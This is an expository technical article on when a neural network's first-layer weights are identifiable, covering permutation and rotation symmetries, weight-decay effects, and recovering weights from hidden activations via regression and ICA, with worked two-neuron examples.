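# Identifying and explaining a neural network's first-layer weights when the hidden layer can be rotated

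## What a first layer computes and where the ambiguity comes from

A feed-forward neural network is a function that alternates matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the entries of the matrices, the network's weights, through many small corrections that bring the outputs closer to known examples. A network with one hidden layer has the form

f(x) = W2 φ(W1 x)

Here x is a list of d input numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the samples of a signal. W1 is a matrix with m rows and d columns, and W1 x is the vector of preactivations. The nonlinear function φ usually acts on each entry separately; two common choices are relu(z) = max(z, 0) and tanh. W2 combines the vector of activations, φ(W1 x), into the output. Hidden neuron i computes φ(w_i · x), where w_i is the i-th row of W1. Most practical networks also add a constant, the bias, to each preactivation.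 The formulas here omit it because it is equivalent to the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

People trying to understand a trained network often start with its first-layer weight matrix, W1, because it is the only matrix that acts directly on the input. But many measurements of a network fit a family of first-layer matrices equally well, and some explanation methods deliberately replace W1 with another member of such a family that is easier to interpret.

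### Reading the matrix

Explaining a network by reading W1 means looking at its entries, usually as a picture, and inferring what the layer does with its input. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and notes that researchers commonly show pictures of first-layer weights in vision models but rarely look at any others. First-layer weights connect to red, green and blue pixels, so a neuron's row is a small image. A weight deeper in the network connects two unlabelled quantities, so its value means little until someone works out what both represent.

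Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied small networks that play video games on a 10 × 10 grid, with separate input channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so each first-layer weight belongs to a known cell and kind of object. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, calls these labels a semantic anchor. For each input cell, Goworek and colleagues plotted the overall size of the 32 weights that leave it. The heat maps clearly show the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, working from the raw numbers, recovered much the same layout for three new games but mostly missed the rules, such as which action whacks a mole.

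The heat maps largely show where objects appeared in the training data. If an input cell stays inactive throughout training, its weights get no updates and keep their small starting values.

### Ordered columns, unordered rows

Column j of W1 holds the weights that leave input j, so the columns follow the order of the input: neighbouring pixels or time points have neighbouring columns. The rows have no such order, because training starts from random weights and does not favour any ordering of the hidden neurons. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, call weight matrices of this kind "scrambled". A matrix between two hidden layers differs from an ordered form by two unknown linear transformations, one on its left and one on its right. W1 has only the unknown transformation on the left, because its columns are already ordered.

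If the rows were merely out of order, this would hardly matter, since a reader can go through them in any sequence. The more serious possibility is that the rows are the wrong thing to look at, and that weighted sums of them would make more sense. Take any invertible m × m matrix P. Since P^-1 P is the identity,

f(x) = W2 φ(P^-1 P W1 x)

for every input, and a reader may now study P W1 in place of W1. Each row of P W1 is a weighted sum of the original rows, and because P is invertible, no information about the preactivations goes missing. Amey and colleagues choose a rotation P that makes the hidden signals smooth, which they call descrambling, and Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, later worked out which rotations this selects.

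It is easy to conclude too much from the inserted identity. The output stays the same because P^-1 undoes P before φ acts, so the network is exactly the one it was before. For P W1 to serve as the first layer of a network in its own right, φ has to act on the mixed preactivations P W1 x, and a new second layer has to make up for the difference. This works for every W2 and every input when some invertible matrix B satisfies

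φ(P z) = B φ(z) for all z,

because W2 B^-1 can then take the place of W2. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of such matrices P the intertwiner group of φ. Without a nonlinear function every invertible P belongs to it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use the purely linear network W2 W1 x to make the point that a single neuron could then stand for any feature whatever.

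With a nonlinear φ that treats all neurons alike, reordering still works. If P is a permutation matrix, then φ(P z) = P φ(z), and Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give the proof in one line:

W2 P^T φ(P W1 x) = W2 P^T P φ(W1 x) = W2 φ(W1 x)

Let φ be ReLU and let P = -I, which for two neurons is a half-turn. At z = (-1, -1), the original activations φ(z) are both zero, so B φ(z) is zero for every B. But φ(P z) = (1, 1), so no second layer can compensate for the rotation on all inputs.

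Three questions are therefore worth keeping apart:

- Does the network have a symmetry? That is, can P W1 replace W1, with a suitable change to W2, so that the function stays the same? For the symmetries above, the answer depends on φ.
- Does a measurement determine W1? Someone records hidden activations, gradients or outputs, and asks which matrices would have produced the same record. The answer depends on what they recorded.
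- Is P W1 easier to read than W1? This depends on the reader and on the score for readability. It makes sense to ask it even about a network whose weights sit in a file and are known exactly.

Rotating a layer's weights can change the function it computes without changing the training loss. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a linear map W x with a loss that depends only on inner products between the outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating W changes the outputs but preserves their inner products, so the loss stays the same. Anyone who could observe only the loss would therefore be unable to distinguish W from a rotated version of it.

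### Identifiability, and three groups of changes

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if observations determine it. Zhao and colleagues call a network's parameters identifiable up to a group G of transformations if any two parameter settings that compute the same function are related by a transformation in G. The same definition works for a measurement M of the first layer. W1 is identifiable from M up to G if M(W) = M(W') only when W' = g W for some g in G. If G contains only the identity, the measurement determines W1 completely.

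*Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020) studies which networks produce a given function f when all of f is known. For tanh networks, under known conditions, only the original network does, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. The answer is more complicated for ReLU networks. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) points out that a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights without changing f. Theorems about recovering W1 therefore need conditions that rule out such neurons.

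Three groups of m × m matrices recur. The table gives the number of continuous parameters each group leaves undetermined in a layer of 32 neurons, the width of the game networks above.

| Changes to W1 | What happens to the rows | What stays fixed | Free parameters, m = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering with sign or scale | They move, and flip sign or change length | Each row, up to its place and its sign or length | 0 with signs, 32 with scales |
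| Rotations R, with R^T R = I | They mix, with lengths in the hidden space preserved | W1^T W1 | 496 |
| All invertible matrices A | They mix freely | The set of all weighted sums of the rows | 1,024 |

Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh is an odd function. Multiplying a relu neuron's incoming weights by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the output unchanged, because relu(c z) = c relu(z). Reorderings with sign flips are rotations, and rotations are invertible matrices. Rescalings are also invertible, but they are not rotations.

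The rows of the table differ greatly in what a reader can safely infer. If only the order and signs of the neurons are undetermined, each neuron's weights can be interpreted separately. Under a rotational ambiguity, a single neuron's weights mean nothing by themselves, but the overall strength of each input can still be determined. Under a linear ambiguity, that strength is also undetermined, and a reader can only tell which changes to the input leave all preactivations unchanged.

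The rows of W1 can be hard to interpret even once they are determined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the neuron directions a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as an activation function, makes them special, but notes that meaningful features often don't align with them even then. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies identifiability to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. Its experiments on small trained networks found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations for any given circuit. Rotating W1 for readability may also fail to give a unique explanation, since more than one rotation may achieve the best score.

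### Singular values, whitening and the Gram matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as W1 = U S V^T. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the hidden space, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative strengths. Amey and colleagues read the three parts as the signals a layer expects to receive (V), the amplification it applies to each (S), and the signals it sends out in response (U). A rotation of the hidden units gives

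R W1 = (R U) S V^T

and so alters U alone. Amey and colleagues warn that the singular vectors of a scrambled matrix are scrambled too, which for the first layer is true of U and too pessimistic about V. The input patterns and their strengths are the same in every rotated version of W1. There is a limit to this: the SVD fixes each singular vector only up to sign, and if two strengths are equal, it leaves the two corresponding patterns free to mix.

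Entry (i, j) of the data's covariance matrix Σ is the average product of the deviations of x_i and x_j from their means. Data are white if their mean is zero and Σ = I, so that all inputs have unit variance and no two are correlated. Whitening means multiplying centred data by a matrix W that makes them white. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that W must satisfy W^T W = Σ^-1, which W = Q Σ^-1/2 does for any rotation Q. They compare five standard choices of W and find, for each, a criterion under which it is the best. For instance, setting Q = I keeps the new variables as close as possible to the old ones, while whitening by principal components concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few new variables. The covariance gives no reason to prefer one choice over another, so the choice depends on how the whitened variables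 will be used.

Whitening also simplifies the covariance of the hidden preactivations from W1 Σ W1^T to W1 W1^T = U S² U^T, where S² holds the squared strengths of the m hidden directions (zero for directions orthogonal to the column space of W1).

The Gram matrix W1^T W1 reverses the order of the two factors. Its entry (i, j) is the inner product of columns i and j, so it compares inputs with one another, whereas W1 W1^T compares neurons, a distinction that *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) also draws. The Gram matrix fixes W1 up to a rotation of the hidden units, and the proof takes two lines:

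1. If W' = R W1 with R^T R = I, then W'^T W' = W1^T R^T R W1 = W1^T W1.
2. If W' also has m rows and W'^T W' = W1^T W1, then W' x and W1 x have the same length for every x, so the map from W1 x to W' x preserves lengths and extends to a rotation R with W' = R W1.

The map in the second line is well defined because if two inputs have the same W1 x, W1 sends their difference to zero, and W' must do so too. Substituting the SVD W1 = U S V^T gives W1^T W1 = V S^T S V^T, which contains the input patterns and their strengths but not U.

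The heat maps of the game networks use even less information. They show the size of the weights leaving each input, which is the length of a column of W1, or the square root of a diagonal entry of W1^T W1. Rotating the 32 hidden units by any R would leave every map unchanged. Goworek and colleagues ran a control that shuffled the weights within each matrix, which erased the pattern because it moved values between columns. Shuffling whole rows would have left the maps unchanged. So successfully reading a game's layout from the maps is not evidence that the individual neurons are meaningful, or that anyone needs to know them.

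### A network with two neurons

A very small network makes it possible to check claims about recovery by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, with weights

w1 = (0.6, 0.8) and w2 = (-0.8, 0.6)

and the output

f(x) = relu(w1 · x) + relu(w2 · x)

In this example, the lower-case w1 and w2 are the two rows of the matrix W1, and the second layer W2 is (1, 1). The rows are orthogonal, and both have length one, so neither neuron is stronger than the other. Neither row lies along an input axis, so a method that returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) has failed to find the neurons. With both output weights fixed at one, the function f determines the two neurons up to their order.

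## When rotating the hidden layer leaves the network unchanged

Without its relu functions, the two-neuron network would compute

f(x) = w1 · x + w2 · x = -0.2 x_1 + 1.4 x_2

Many other pairs of neurons give the same function, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) with output weights -0.2 and 1.4, so nobody could recover w1 and w2 from f. With relu, f does determine the two neurons. Whether rotating the hidden layer leaves a network unchanged therefore depends mainly on the nonlinearity. Linear networks allow every rotation and every other invertible mixing of the hidden layer, though training often narrows the choice of weights.

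### Linear networks

A two-layer linear network computes W2 W1 x, so replacing W1 with Q W1 and W2 with W2 Q^-1 leaves its outputs unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for all the weights that give such a network the lowest possible squared error on its training data, and sorted these solutions by what else they minimise. In the table, the columns of X are the training inputs, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and the hidden representation is W1 X.

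| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the error | What stays free in the hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost everything |
| Least-squares | ‖W2 W1‖² | Almost everything |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W1 X‖² + ‖W2‖² | A rotation |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² | A rotation |

A general solution can respond in any way to input directions that never occur in the training data, whereas the output of a least-squares solution doesn't depend on them. Neither condition determines how the overall map is divided between the two layers. The hidden representation must keep the information needed to produce the output, but its geometry is otherwise almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this by choosing weights that solved a small task about items in a hierarchy and made a plot of the items' hidden vectors look like an elephant.

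Minimum weight-norm solutions are far more restricted. Let U S V^T be the SVD of the least-squares map from inputs to outputs (the SVD of the product W2 W1 here, not of W1). Then

W1 = R √S V^T and W2 = U √S R^T

where R has orthonormal columns and is otherwise arbitrary. Multiplying the two gives U S V^T, since R^T R = I. The Gram matrix is W1^T W1 = V S V^T, which does not contain R. So the training data fix the input patterns and their strengths, while the individual rows of W1 depend on an arbitrary R. In the hierarchy task the hidden vectors looked unstructured, but their inner products reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

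Robustness to noise in the weights can push a network towards the restricted solutions, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Input noise raises the expected error in proportion to ‖W2 W1‖², which depends only on the overall map, so it favours least-squares solutions without further constraining the hidden layer. Noise in W1 passes through W2, so the error it adds grows with ‖W2‖². Noise in W2 multiplies the hidden vectors, so the error it adds grows with ‖W1 X‖². For suitably scaled weight noise, Braun and colleagues prove that only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error. If the inputs are white, these are the same as the minimum weight-norm solutions. If not, the two types have different inner products between hidden vectors, although the data determine these products in both cases.

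Good performance on new data does not narrow the choice either, because the solutions with the lowest error on a second data set also allow arbitrary hidden representations. These results show which solutions are robust but do not establish that a given training method finds them.

### How penalties on the weights shrink the ambiguity

Many people train networks with a penalty on the size of the weights, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay. Its effect is easiest to follow in a linear autoencoder, a linear network trained to reproduce its input through a hidden layer of k units, usually far fewer than the inputs. It does this best by projecting the data onto their top k principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. Without a penalty, the rows of W1 span the subspace of these directions, but they can be any invertible mixture of them.

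Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, started from a report that the SVD of a trained autoencoder's weights recovered the individual principal directions, which this symmetry seemed to rule out. They checked the code and found that training had included the penalty λ(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²). They then proved that this penalty reduces the ambiguity from all invertible matrices to rotations, because ‖Q‖² + ‖Q^-1‖² is smallest when Q is a rotation. For example, if a single hidden unit has both weights equal to 1, doubling one and halving the other raises the sum of squares from 2 to 4.25.

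At the minimum, W1 is the transpose of W2 and has the form

W1 = O D U^T

Here the columns of U are the principal directions, O is an arbitrary rotation, and D is diagonal. The i-th entry of D is √(1 - λ/σ_i²), where σ_i² measures how much the data vary along direction i, and the network drops any direction with σ_i² below λ. This factorization is an SVD of W1, so we can recover the principal directions from W1 up to sign if the σ_i are all different, although the rows of W1 are still mixtures of those directions.

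Penalising the product of the two layers, through λ‖W2 W1‖², still allows any invertible mixing of the hidden units, much as robustness to input noise does. Kunin and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden units on images of handwritten digits, using either this penalty or separate penalties on each layer. The singular vectors of W2 matched the principal directions only with the separate penalties.

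To make the rows themselves readable, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, gave each hidden unit its own penalty, with λ_1 < λ_2 < ... < λ_k. Two hidden units are enough to see why this works. If O is a rotation by an angle θ, and d_1 > d_2 are the entries of D, the penalty on W1 is

λ_1 d_1² + λ_2 d_2² + (λ_2 - λ_1)(d_1² - d_2²) sin²θ

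The reconstruction error does not depend on θ, and the penalty is lowest when sin θ = 0. The first row is then the first principal direction and the second row is the second, each up to sign. Bao and colleagues prove the general case. If every λ_i is small enough that the penalty does not eliminate any of the k directions, the rows at any global minimum are the principal directions in order, up to sign.

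The same formula suggests a practical problem, because the slope along θ is very shallow when the penalties or the strengths are close together. Bao and colleagues found that gradient descent quickly reached the right subspace but then took very long to find the right rotation, and that this delay got worse with more hidden units. The training loss barely changed during this second stage, so a loss that has stopped falling is poor evidence that the rows have settled. A modified update rule that explicitly accounts for rotation was much faster.

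Training can also narrow the choice with no penalty at all. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a linear network (I + W2)(I + W1)x to copy white inputs x when the training labels were noisy, y = x + ε. Stochastic gradient descent computes each correction from a small random batch of examples, and its noisy steps act approximately like a penalty on large gradients. Write M for I + W1, the matrix that multiplies the input. Among all the weights that copy the input exactly, this implicit penalty is lowest when

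M^T M = Σ_ε^1/2

where Σ_ε is the covariance of the label noise. This determines the Gram matrix of M and leaves a rotation free, and the trained networks closely matched the prediction. Copying treats all input directions alike, so the strengths in M are a record of the noise in the labels and say nothing about the task. A reader who took them for the features that matter most to the network would be misled, even though training reliably reproduces them.

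### Nonlinear functions that act on each neuron separately

Now put the relu functions back into the two-neuron network. Its rows are perpendicular and have length one, so W1 is itself a rotation, and P = W1^T turns it into the identity matrix. The second layer that would compensate in a linear network is W2 P^-1 = W2 W1 = (-0.2, 1.4). At x = (1, 0) the two versions give:

| | Preactivations | Activations | Output |
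|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (0.6, -0.8) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Rotated and compensated | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | -0.2 |

The relu in the original network sets the -0.8 to zero. After the rotation, neither preactivation is negative, so the output is the same as that of the linear network. No choice of output weights can make the rotated network match the original on all inputs, because at x = (-1, 0) both rotated activations are zero and the rotated network must give 0, while the original gives 0.8. At x = (0, 1), both networks give 1.4 because none of the preactivations is negative before or after the rotation. Someone who tested only inputs of this kind would wrongly conclude that the rotation leaves the network unchanged.

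Godfrey and colleagues prove a general result for any φ that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points. If φ(P z) = B φ(z) for all z, with P and B invertible, then P has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. The main step is to differentiate entry i of both sides with respect to z_j:

φ'(P_i1 z_1 + ... + P_im z_m) P_ij = B_ij φ'(z_j)

If row i had nonzero entries in columns j and k, varying z_k with z_j fixed would change the left side but not the right, because φ' is not constant. So each row has only one nonzero entry, and P can only reorder and rescale the neurons. For relu, the scale factors must be positive. For tanh, *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) lists reorderings with sign flips. The only rotations with one nonzero entry per row are reorderings with sign flips, so no rotation that mixes neurons leaves the network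 unchanged.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Reordering and positively rescaling the channels reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did. In a larger classifier, ResNet-50, they counted how many hidden units matched human concepts. Random rotations lowered the count when a relu acted on the layer's output, but not in a version without that relu.

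The condition φ(P z) = B φ(z) covers only symmetries that work with every second layer, and a particular second layer may allow more. Take φ(z) = z² and output weights that all equal one. Then

f(x) = ‖W1 x‖² = x^T W1^T W1 x

and every rotation of the hidden layer leaves f unchanged, although φ acts on each neuron separately. Ruling out such accidents for tanh and relu takes theorems about the whole function.

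### When the function determines the neurons

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the conditions go back to work by Sussmann in 1992. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, call a network irreducible if

- every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight,
- no two hidden neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, even after a change of sign, and
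- every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero outgoing weight.

If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden neurons and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. The networks need to agree only on a small open region of inputs, because tanh is smooth enough that a network's outputs there determine its outputs everywhere. An irreducible network with m hidden neurons therefore has 2^m m! equivalent sets of weights, or eight for two neurons. The result also holds for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^-z), except that flipping a neuron's signs shifts the output by a constant, which the output bias can cancel.

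If a network breaks these conditions, its weights can vary continuously without changing its function. A neuron with no incoming weights produces a constant, which the output bias can replace. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) describes how to remove or merge such neurons without changing the function.

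In practice, two networks' outputs rarely agree exactly. Bioli and colleagues prove that if the outputs of a sequence of tanh networks approach those of an irreducible network with the same number of neurons, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. Together with identifiability, this means that the weights approach those of the irreducible network, up to order and signs. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't establish how close the outputs must be before the rows are trustworthy. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) cites a proof by Fefferman that, under extra assumptions on the weights, the function of a deep tanh network determines its weights up to the same changes.

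ReLU networks have more exceptions, because relu(z) - relu(-z) = z. Two neurons that face in opposite directions can combine into a purely linear function, in which the position of the kink disappears. For one input, *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* gives the example

x = relu(x - t) - relu(t - x) + t

which holds for every t, so the function x cannot reveal the biases. Its authors, Stock and Gribonval, call two neurons twins if the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of the other's. Another of their examples has no twins:

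relu(-x) + relu(x - 1) = relu(x) + relu(1 - x) - 1

Both sides are the same function, which is flat between 0 and 1 and rises on either side, but the neurons on the right point in the opposite direction. Reversing a neuron changes the function by a linear term, and here the two terms sum to a constant, which the output bias absorbs.

Stock and Gribonval's theorem gives conditions that exclude both problems. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output, let a_i be the outgoing weight of neuron i. The function on some bounded set of inputs determines all the weights, up to reordering and positive scaling, exactly when there are no twins and the sum of a_i w_i is nonzero for every non-empty group of neurons. The two-neuron network meets these conditions because its rows are not parallel, neither is zero, and their sum is (-0.2, 1.4). The theorem assumes that the necessary function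 values are known, and recovering the weights from actual queries requires an algorithm.

Wide trained networks may well fail such conditions, at least approximately, because they can contain duplicated or nearly unused neurons and the data may never vary along some input directions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered it so that the hidden activations of 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Preserving these predictions is a much weaker requirement than computing the same function on all inputs, but it is often the only one that anyone checks.

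### Scale in ReLU networks

Even when a ReLU network is otherwise fully identifiable, the length of each row of its first-layer weight matrix is undetermined. Carmo Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random positive rescalings to the neurons of a trained network and compensated for them in the second layer. The average change in output never exceeded about 10^-17, which is rounding error.

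This also affects the Gram matrix. Rotations leave W1^T W1 unchanged, but rescaling the rows by a diagonal matrix D turns it into W1^T D² W1. In the two-neuron network, W1^T W1 is the identity, so both inputs appear equally strong and unrelated. Double w1 and halve its output weight, and the function stays exactly the same, but the Gram matrix becomes

[2.08, 1.44; 1.44, 2.92]

with the semicolon separating its rows. The second input now looks stronger than the first, and the two look related. A map of input strengths, like those of the game networks, therefore depends partly on how a ReLU network happens to divide its scale between the layers.

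One remedy is to fix a convention for each neuron's scale. Carmo Terin multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by √(n_2/n_1) and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor, where n_1 and n_2 are the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. This balances the neuron by making the two lengths equal. Row lengths can then be compared between networks, and what each network computes is unchanged. The original two-neuron network is already balanced.

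### Isotropic activation functions

Rotation becomes an exact symmetry again if the nonlinear function treats all directions of the hidden space alike. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, studies functions of the form

φ(z) = σ(‖z‖) z/‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the length of the vector z and σ is an ordinary function of one number, such as tanh. The function changes the length of the hidden vector and keeps its direction. A rotation does the reverse, so the order of the two makes no difference: φ(R z) = R φ(z). The weights R W1 and W2 R^T therefore compute the same function as W1 and W2, just as they do for a reordering in an ordinary network. Replacing relu in the two-neuron network by the isotropic version of tanh shows the difference. At x = (1, 0) the preactivation vector (0.6, -0.8) has length one, so φ multiplies it by tanh(1),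 or about 0.762, and the output is about -0.152. The rotated network multiplies (1, 0) by the same factor, and its second layer (-0.2, 1.4) again gives -0.152. The symmetry does not extend to all invertible matrices, because stretching the hidden space changes lengths.

Such a network has no preferred set of neurons, which Bird exploits by taking the SVD of a middle layer and absorbing the resulting rotations into the neighbouring layers. Each hidden unit then connects to just one unit in the next layer, so units with weak connections are easy to find and remove. Bird also proposes choosing the rotation by ICA, to make the hidden units easier to interpret. In either case, the rotated weights define a network that computes the same function.

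An ordinary relu or tanh network does not allow this. For a rotation P, the rows of P W1 correctly give the rotated preactivations, but the nonlinear function acts on the original ones. P W1 therefore describes the layer in other coordinates and cannot simply replace W1. In the two-neuron network, a convenient choice of P makes P W1 the identity matrix, which is easy to read, but a reader who treated its rows as the neurons' weights would predict -0.2 where the network gives 0.6.

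## Recovering the weights from hidden activations

Recordings of the hidden layer may determine all of W1 or only part of it. This depends on whether the recordings include the inputs, whether an unknown matrix has mixed the hidden signals, and, if so, whether it mixed them before or after the nonlinear function.

### Known inputs and known preactivations

Suppose someone records n inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the matching preactivations as the columns of Z. Then Z = W1 X, and linear regression gives

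W1 = Z X^+

where X^+ is the pseudoinverse of X, the matrix that produces the least-squares solution. The result is exact if the inputs span the whole input space, which takes at least d of them. Even the order of the rows is known, because each row of Z belongs to a particular neuron.

If the inputs span only part of the space, regression returns W1 X X^+, where X X^+ is the projection onto that part. Each estimated row is the projection of the true row, so it lacks any component outside the span. In the two-neuron network, suppose every recorded input is a multiple of (1, 1). Regression then gives (0.7, 0.7) for w1 and (-0.1, -0.1) for w2. These estimates reproduce every recorded preactivation, but they lie on a single line, while the true rows are perpendicular. For the same reason, regression on recordings of normal play cannot recover the game networks' weights for cells that never became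 active.

Directions in which the inputs vary only slightly cause a milder version of this problem. If the recorded preactivations contain errors E, the estimate of W1 is off by E X^+, which is largest in those directions.

Recording activations instead of preactivations makes little difference as long as the activations haven't been mixed. We can invert tanh entry by entry. ReLU sets negative preactivations to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so we can run a separate regression for each neuron on the inputs that activate it, provided those inputs span the input space.

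### An unknown mixing of the preactivations

Suppose the recording is Y = A W1 X, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. Regression gives the product A W1 but cannot separate its factors, just as it cannot separate the two layers of a linear network. Because of this linear ambiguity, we can recover only the row space of W1, which is the set of all weighted sums of its rows.

In the two-neuron network, the row space is the whole plane, as it would be for any two non-parallel rows. If we know that A is a rotation, the recording also determines the Gram matrix, so we can recover the weights up to a rotation.

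### Why ICA finds the data's sources

ICA is a candidate method because it is designed to undo an unknown linear mixing. As Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) explain in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, it first whitens the data and then searches for directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a signal with mean zero and variance one, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian signal. The search works because mixtures of independent signals tend to be closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves.

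However, W1 is only part of the mixing. Suppose the data are x = M s, where the entries of s are independent non-Gaussian sources, and both M and W1 are invertible.

1. The recorded signals are y = A W1 x = (A W1 M) s.
2. ICA treats the whole product A W1 M as the unknown mixing. It returns a matrix B such that B y = G s, where G only reorders and rescales the sources.
3. Therefore B A W1 M = G, and so B A W1 = G M^-1.

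The left side of the last equation is ICA's estimate of the first layer. The right side does not contain W1, so ICA would have returned the same estimate for any other invertible W1. It has recovered M^-1, which is a property of the data.

For example, let each of the two inputs be +1 or -1, independently and with equal probability. The inputs are the sources, so M = I. ICA on any invertible mixture of the two-neuron network's preactivations then returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to order and scale, and neither vector matches the weights of either neuron.

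ICA's answer matches W1 only if W1 separates the data into their sources. Training can produce weights that come close to doing this. Ricci and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, with those ICA found from 100,000 image patches from ImageNet, the collection AlexNet was trained on. Both sets were Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. The principal components of the patches looked more like waves stretching across the whole patch. In three classifiers, the excess kurtosis of the first-layer projections rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, which is also when AlexNet's Gabor filters formed.

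If ICA on mixed preactivations returns filters that resemble W1, this may reveal something real about how training shapes first layers, but it is poor evidence that ICA recovered the weights. A simple control is to replace W1 with a random invertible matrix and run ICA again. If the same filters appear, they came from the data.

ICA can also miss real sources when it has too few samples. Ricci and colleagues report that polynomial-time algorithms need roughly d² samples to find a single non-Gaussian direction among d inputs, and they prove that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs roughly d⁴. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples versus 100 million. On ImageNet patches, about d² samples were enough for FastICA because natural images are strongly non-Gaussian.

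No number of samples can reveal the rotation if the preactivations z are isotropic Gaussian, meaning independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance. Their probability density depends only on the length of z, which a rotation preserves, so R z has exactly the same distribution as z for every rotation R. Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, note that ICA can then recover a mixing matrix only up to a rotation, and that the identity matrix is as good an answer as any.

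### What the ReLU adds

Applying the nonlinearity before the mixing changes this completely. If the two-neuron network receives independent standard Gaussian inputs, its preactivations are also independent standard Gaussians, because its weight rows are perpendicular and have length one. The table compares these preactivations with the activations.

| | Preactivations | Activations |
|---|---|---|
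| Each signal | Standard Gaussian | Zero half the time, otherwise a positive Gaussian value |
| Plot of one signal against the other | A round cloud | A quarter of the points at the origin, a quarter on each axis, a quarter between the axes |
| Excess kurtosis along one neuron | 0 | 2.41 |
| Excess kurtosis halfway between the neurons | 0 | 1.20 |

Unlike the round cloud, the plot of the activations can look different after a rotation, and both its shape and its kurtosis identify the neurons.

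Suppose someone records y = A relu(W1 x) with

A = [2, 1; 1, 2]

A quarter of the recorded points are then at zero, a quarter lie on the ray through (2, 1), and a quarter on the ray through (1, 2). These rays point along the columns of A, so a plot of y determines A up to the order and scale of its columns. Inverting A gives the two activations, and regressing each activation on the inputs that make it positive gives w1 and w2, again up to order and scale.

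Looking for rays stops working in larger layers because the inputs that produce them become too rare. If 32 neurons have perpendicular weight rows, only about one Gaussian input in 134 million activates exactly one of them. A practical algorithm has to use zeros that occur more often.

### Exact recovery from Gaussian inputs

Bakshi and colleagues study outputs of the form Y = A relu(W1 X), where A and W1 are unknown and the inputs are Gaussian. They assume that A and W1 both have rank m, the number of hidden neurons, which requires at least m inputs and m outputs. Their bounds also depend on the condition numbers of A and W1. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and a large one means that some rows or columns are almost redundant.

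The algorithm is simplest when the rows of W1 are perpendicular unit vectors and the inputs are white. The activations are then independent, so ICA applies to them:

1. If there are more than m outputs, multiply Y by a random matrix to reduce them to m signals.
2. Run ICA on these signals to estimate how the activations were mixed. This step does not use X.
3. Undo the estimated mixing and round very small values to zero. With a good enough estimate, this shows exactly which inputs leave each neuron inactive.
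4. For each neuron, find a weighted sum of the rows of Y that is zero on all the inputs that leave it inactive.
5. Regress this sum on the inputs that activate the neuron. After scaling to length one, the result is the neuron's row of W1.

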